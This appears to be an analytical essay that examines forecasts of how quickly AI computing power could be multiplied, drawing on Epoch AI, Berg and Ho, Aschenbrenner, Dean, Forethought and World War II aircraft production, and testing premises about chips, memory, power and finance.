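Some training now works in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. The attempts are independent, and machines can produce them with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 with more than 800 machines over the internet. The machines making attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights, so about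 80% of the work was easy to spread out.

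## Estimates of how fast computing power could be multiplied

By taking over existing machines, a developer can increase its computing power faster than the world's supply grows, but only until no machines are left to take. After that, its growth depends on how fast the industry can build more. Several researchers have tried to estimate that speed, and their dates for the first trillion-dollar system range from 2030 to 2035.

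### A year longer for every tenfold increase

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of AI computing power would soon slow because larger projects take longer to finish. A developer can rent a few hundred GPUs within days, but the largest projects need new power plants or even new fabs.

| Spending by one developer | What it has to wait for | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | About 0 |
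| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4–5 |

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Its table implies slightly more, since a hundredfold increase from $3 billion to $300 billion adds about three years.

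Epoch AI's forecast starts from OpenAI's computing power, which was worth over $15 billion in mid-2025. If that kept growing at the recent rate of 2.2 times a year, it would reach $1 trillion, a 67-fold increase, in log(67) ÷ log(2.2) = 5.3 years, or around the end of 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

It isn't obvious where a five-year delay comes from. A 67-fold increase is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step gives a delay of 1.8 years. Epoch AI says the delays "accumulate", which suggests that a developer builds in stages and waits for the results of each before starting the next. On that assumption, the published date can be rebuilt quite closely:

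1. A year of ordinary growth multiplies computing power by 2.2, which is 0.34 of a tenfold step.
2. Each stage therefore takes 0.34 years longer than the one before. The first takes 1.34 years, the second 1.68, and so on.
3. Over 5.3 stages, the extra time adds up to roughly 0.34 × 5.3² ÷ 2 = 4.8 years.

The forecast depends mostly on whether developers wait to finish one campus before starting the next. If they overlap construction, longer lead times delay the trillion-dollar system by about two years instead of five. OpenAI's partners, for example, began work at Milam in Texas before Abilene was finished. Labs often can't wait for proof of demand. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), they have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and they lose customers if they buy too little.

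The one-year rule is also uncertain. Near the end of its article, Epoch AI puts the extra lead time at eight months per tenfold increase and says four months is plausible. The same staged calculation would give a delay of 3.2 years using eight months, or 1.6 years using four.

### The record since then

OpenAI's spending has grown faster since Epoch AI made this forecast. The 2.2-fold growth was the rise in its yearly computing costs from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Most of that pays for renting machines, so the increase partly reflects OpenAI taking a larger share of the world's supply.

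The largest single sites have kept growing too:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million |

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The trend is based on only ten record-setting dates. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes to allow for errors, its estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

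The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months (2.3-fold a year) according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest of the growth in computing power, about 1.4-fold a year, came from chips that do more work per watt.

Lead times may now be slowing the growth of the largest sites. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight campus to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, followed by a site at Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI has since moved its estimate for Hyperion to the end of 2028. The pause of more than a year and Hyperion's delay are roughly what we would expect from the lead-time argument.

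### What a national programme could buy

The lead-time argument assumes cautious investors. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) ask what would happen if the American government removed that caution by starting a national project. In their scenario, the government pools private computing power and spends as large a share of the economy on the project as the country spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings.

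The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equal to $122 billion a year today. NASA received 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure for three years:

peak speed = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s

The factor of 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, with the other fifth going to other things. The three numbers in brackets are for the three years, with hardware speed per dollar improving by 30% each year. The last factor is an H100's speed per dollar with 16-bit numbers.

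Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed. At 40% utilisation over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the machines would perform

1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho also estimate the total by adding the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion after depreciation, to expected purchases of $230 billion a year. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents. They say these machines could do 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but their assumptions give about 1.8 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 is therefore reasonable. That figure is 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run.

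The date is a little optimistic. A 100-day run ending in December 2027 has to start by mid-September, so machines delivered in the last months of the year would arrive too late to help much.

### Pooling does most of the work

Almost none of the gain in Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents comes from making more chips, so the estimate supports the claim less strongly than it appears to. They get the figure by extending the existing trend in Nvidia's revenue. The government project they describe would spend about as much as private companies were going to spend anyway, but would put the machines under one organisation.

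They estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. That fits later data. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI had. A government could also turn to the hardware's owners. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at that time. If they owned the same share of the working machines, they had roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, or 6.5 times OpenAI's total.

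The rest of the 400-fold jump would come from ordinary growth and from using every machine for a single training run. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and labs use much of the rest for experiments. A national project could stop both for 100 days, though around a billion users would lose access to their chatbot during that time.

The market has already overtaken the programme. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make another 23 million in 2026. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that share holds, the United States will have about 31 million H100-equivalents soon after the end of 2026, a year before Berg and Ho's date, without counting 2026's TPUs or Trainiums.

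Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI data centres, hardware and networking took up about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as the Apollo programme at its peak. The estimate is approximate because official statistics don't separate AI hardware from other computers. Analysts expect the four largest cloud companies to spend nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027, so another $244 billion would add only a fifth. Much of the extra money would go into higher prices, because memory is sold out.

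Unlike companies, the United States government can use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. It used the law more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Berg and Ho suggest using it for power equipment, which would get the project a turbine sooner but delay delivery to whoever was next in line.

They also mention a serious timing problem, because the most likely reason for a crash programme is a conflict over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from.

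### Is 7.4 gigawatts enough?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start from a server with eight H100s, which needs 10,200 watts, and assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year. They add 10% for cooling and losses, then multiply by a utilisation of 0.4. Without the utilisation factor, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts.

The factor is hard to justify, because a chip working at 40% of its peak speed draws more than 40% of its peak power. It still has to run its memory and links, and many of its circuits use electricity while they wait for data. Real sites give a way to check:

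| | Watts of IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, with the 0.4 factor | 250 |
| Berg and Ho, without it | 620 |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 810 |
| All of OpenAI's computing, end of 2025 | 1,090 |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | 1,270 |

With the factor, the national project would need less than a third as much power per unit of computing as Abilene. Without it, the project would need about a quarter less power per unit than Abilene, which is plausible for a fleet that includes many Rubin chips.

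The figures for real sites are for the power they can supply, and the chips may draw less on average. Epoch AI's cost model implies average use of about 60%, or 11 gigawatts here. But a single training run keeps all the chips busy at once, so the builder has to plan for close to the full 18.5 gigawatts.

The correction matters because Berg and Ho argue that the 8.8 gigawatts of new American gas plants planned for 2027 could power the whole project. Those plants couldn't supply 18.5 gigawatts, or even 11. The obstacle is turbines rather than money, since the plants would cost about $20 billion at Berg and Ho's prices.

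The project could avoid most of this problem by leaving the machines in their existing data centres, which already have electricity, and linking them by fibre for training. Berg and Ho chose one giant site as the worst case.

### The trillion-dollar forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a very fast build-up in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he assumes that the largest training cluster keeps growing about 3.2-fold a year:

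| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

He argues that the United States has enough natural gas even for the last row. Supplying 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new wells. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs would finish in ten months. He expected generators and turbines to be harder, but thought combined-cycle plants would take about two years. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that lead times for large turbines have since reached six years.

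Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts that the world's total stock of AI computing power will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. By then, AI data centres would cost $1 trillion a year and need 62 gigawatts. In this forecast, the stock grows about 2.25-fold a year because chips improve 1.35-fold a year and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Dean expected the supply of packaging and memory to double each year, but lowered that figure because newer chips are harder to make.

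These forecasts can now be compared with the record:

| Forecast | Subject | Predicted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW | About 1.2 million, 1.2 GW |
| Situational Awareness | World AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | Close to $1 trillion |
| Dean | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold |
| Dean | World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | Over 43 million if Nvidia meets its forecast |
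| Berg and Ho | American stock, end of 2027 | 27 million | Probably passed about a year early |

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest cluster was very accurate, although the largest site isn't necessarily used as one cluster. The next step in his forecast looks too fast. Epoch AI expected the largest site at the start of 2028 to be Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about a third of his figure for that year.

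Dean thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, but in January 2026 TSMC called its own wafers the main bottleneck. Total output nevertheless exceeded his forecast, partly because Rubin was a bigger improvement than he expected. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's model, so it isn't an independent check.

Predictions of slow growth in AI computing power have so far been wrong, but these forecasts were too low by only a small factor. They all describe computing power doubling or tripling each year, and none includes evidence that more money could make it grow much faster.

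### Could AI build the factories faster?

All of these growth rates assume that people design and run the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* considers what might happen once AI can do nearly all mental work. In the first stage, human workers follow AI instructions, perhaps delivered through a phone that monitors their work.

Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold if average workers and firms became as productive as the best, and people who lost office jobs to AI moved into manual work. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. Former office workers could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these figures gives a 9- to 12-fold increase in output.

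Robots would then make more robots. Forethought gives two estimates of how fast:

- American manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its factories and machines each year. If it made only factories and machines, it could double itself in about two years.
- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But robots could double that quickly only if new factories went up in weeks, about 50 times as fast as now. Forethought therefore lengthens this estimate to one or two years.

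It then adjusts for better management by AI and estimates an initial doubling time of about one year, though the appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Even a doubling every year would be slower than AI computing power is growing now. Robots would matter more for sustaining that growth, because they could expand the power plants, mines and toolmakers that AI will otherwise run short of.

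The tenfold gain would also help some steps much more than others. Better-directed electricians could finish data centres sooner, but better instructions to workers would do little to shorten the three to four months that a logic wafer spends in the fab. Making more wafers at once requires more lithography machines, whose suppliers would have to expand first. AI might eventually redesign the whole process, but Forethought itself expects physical industry to speed up later and more slowly than software.

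### What mobilisation achieved in the 1940s

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are often thinking of the whole American war economy. The United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during World War II, which Aschenbrenner estimates would be equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. Aircraft production is a fair test of how fast such an effort can multiply output, since the government wanted as many planes as possible and cost hardly mattered.

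| Year | American military aircraft built | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | About 6,000 | |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2× |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5× |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8× |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1× |

Production grew eightfold in two years, which would support the claim, but the industry started small and millions of Americans were unemployed. In February 1942 the United States also stopped making civilian cars, which freed some of the best factories in the world. AI has no comparable reserve. The closest equivalent is the wafers that go into phones, which are of little use for AI without extra memory.

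New factories took time to build and ramp up even during the Second World War. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in April 1941 to build the B-24 bomber, which another company had already designed. The plant finished its first complete bomber 17 months later, in September 1942, and only a few dozen by the end of that year. It reached its peak of more than 400 a month in 1944, about three years after breaking ground. TSMC's latest fab in Tainan is due to start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement, so a modern chip factory isn't obviously slower to build than a wartime bomber plant.

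Sales of AI computing power are already growing at a wartime pace, at 2.5-fold a year, or just over sixfold in two years. Wartime mobilisation increased plane production eightfold, but from a much smaller base, and growth slowed every year as the base got larger. Planes also got bigger and better during the war, so counting them understates the growth, while the figures for chips include improvements in quality.

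### Why fourfold growth gets so expensive

Epoch AI illustrates how soon the leading developers could run out of computing power to take over from other companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and their total quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

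From then on, they can quadruple only if the world does. Once growth is steady, quadrupling the stock each year also means quadrupling the computing power that buyers add each year. Chips get about 30% better value annually, so spending has to grow by

4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 times a year

Epoch AI says only that spending would have to "more than double", which allows for faster improvement in chips. Chips' value for money would have to double every year for a doubling of spending to be enough.

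AI spending could be around $1 trillion in 2027. If it grew 3.1-fold a year, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and almost $30 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the world's current annual output. If it doubled each year instead, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, the same as Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI thinks such spending would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

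The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Since each dollar also buys 30% more computing power each year, the amount they can buy grows 2.2-fold annually, not far below the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

### The five premises, one at a time

**A suitable chip already exists.** The newest chips have improved most at the work that customers want. In a November 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. This matters because agents now need fast memory and fast links between chips more than extra arithmetic, so adding H100-equivalents might not add much useful capacity if chips were still designed for older work. A reward offered now can't bring the next chips forward by much.

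**Factories can make many more AI chips.** The main reason to doubt this is the supply of memory. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as an increasingly binding constraint and notes that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM.

Supporters of the claim can reasonably reply that factories have done this before. Epoch AI estimates that additions of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT created a sudden demand for AI chips. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim, and the result supports it. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, measured in computing power, also doubled in one quarter of 2026.

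But AI was a small customer in 2023. The H100 was ready, and Nvidia could take memory, packaging and wafers from a supply chain that mostly served other products. AI now uses around 90% of the HBM and packaging. Broadcom can still double its output by getting a larger share of scarce parts, but the industry as a whole can't double its output that way.

Suppose factories sold 100 units of computing power last year and the world has 150 in total. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, factories will sell 250 units this year and 625 next year, bringing the total to 1,025. Now suppose a reward is meant to double that total. If factories can make only 15% more than planned in the first year, about what spare packaging capacity allowed in 2025, they will sell 288 units. They would then have to sell about 1,610 in the second year, 2.6 times what they had planned, and few of the production lines ordered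 in response would be running at full output by then. On present evidence, factories could not increase computing power much faster than the current trend.

**Builders can find sites and power.** Epoch AI's forecast that no site would clearly outgrow Colossus 2 for about a year is weak evidence against this, because Colossus 2 holds only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power and companies can keep adding capacity at dozens of smaller sites in the meantime.

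Powering the extra chips from a sudden doubling of output is a more serious worry, since Dean's forecast already requires AI data centres to grow from 29 gigawatts in 2026 to 62 in 2027. Renting generators and cutting power use at peak hours could make up some of the shortfall. The premise that there would be enough electricity is therefore doubtful for a doubling within a year and fairly plausible for one spread over two or three, though it hardly matters until factories can make the chips.

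**Somebody commits the money.** The Information reports the opposing view that capital has become the main bottleneck, ahead of computing power. It cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion to meet. The speakers at the event it describes came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that have to borrow heavily, so they would feel a shortage of capital first.

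Epoch AI replies by pointing to the debt financing for Anthropic's data centres. This shows that lenders will fund a very fast-growing company with strong guarantors, but not that they would fund everyone at once.

The war is a better answer to the objection, because a government that is frightened enough can borrow far more than $7 trillion. A large enough reward paid in advance would also satisfy this premise by definition. This leaves open what the money would buy in the first year.

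Berg and Ho raise the best objection to their own argument, which is that a training run 400 times larger than any before it needs smaller trial runs first, and spending more can't easily shorten the time these take. They suggest that such problems may be why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected.

Hardware failures add to the difficulty. If 27 million H100-equivalents were about 3 million Rubin chips, and these failed as often as the chips in Meta's Llama 3 training run, failures would interrupt the run about once a minute. A method that restarts all the machines after each failure would make no progress.

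Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is a possible solution, because it lets the other groups of machines keep working when one breaks down. The largest models Google has trained this way are tiny compared with what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would produce, so nobody knows whether the method would work at that scale. Most of these difficulties don't affect companies that only want to serve more customers, because finished models run well on separate clusters.
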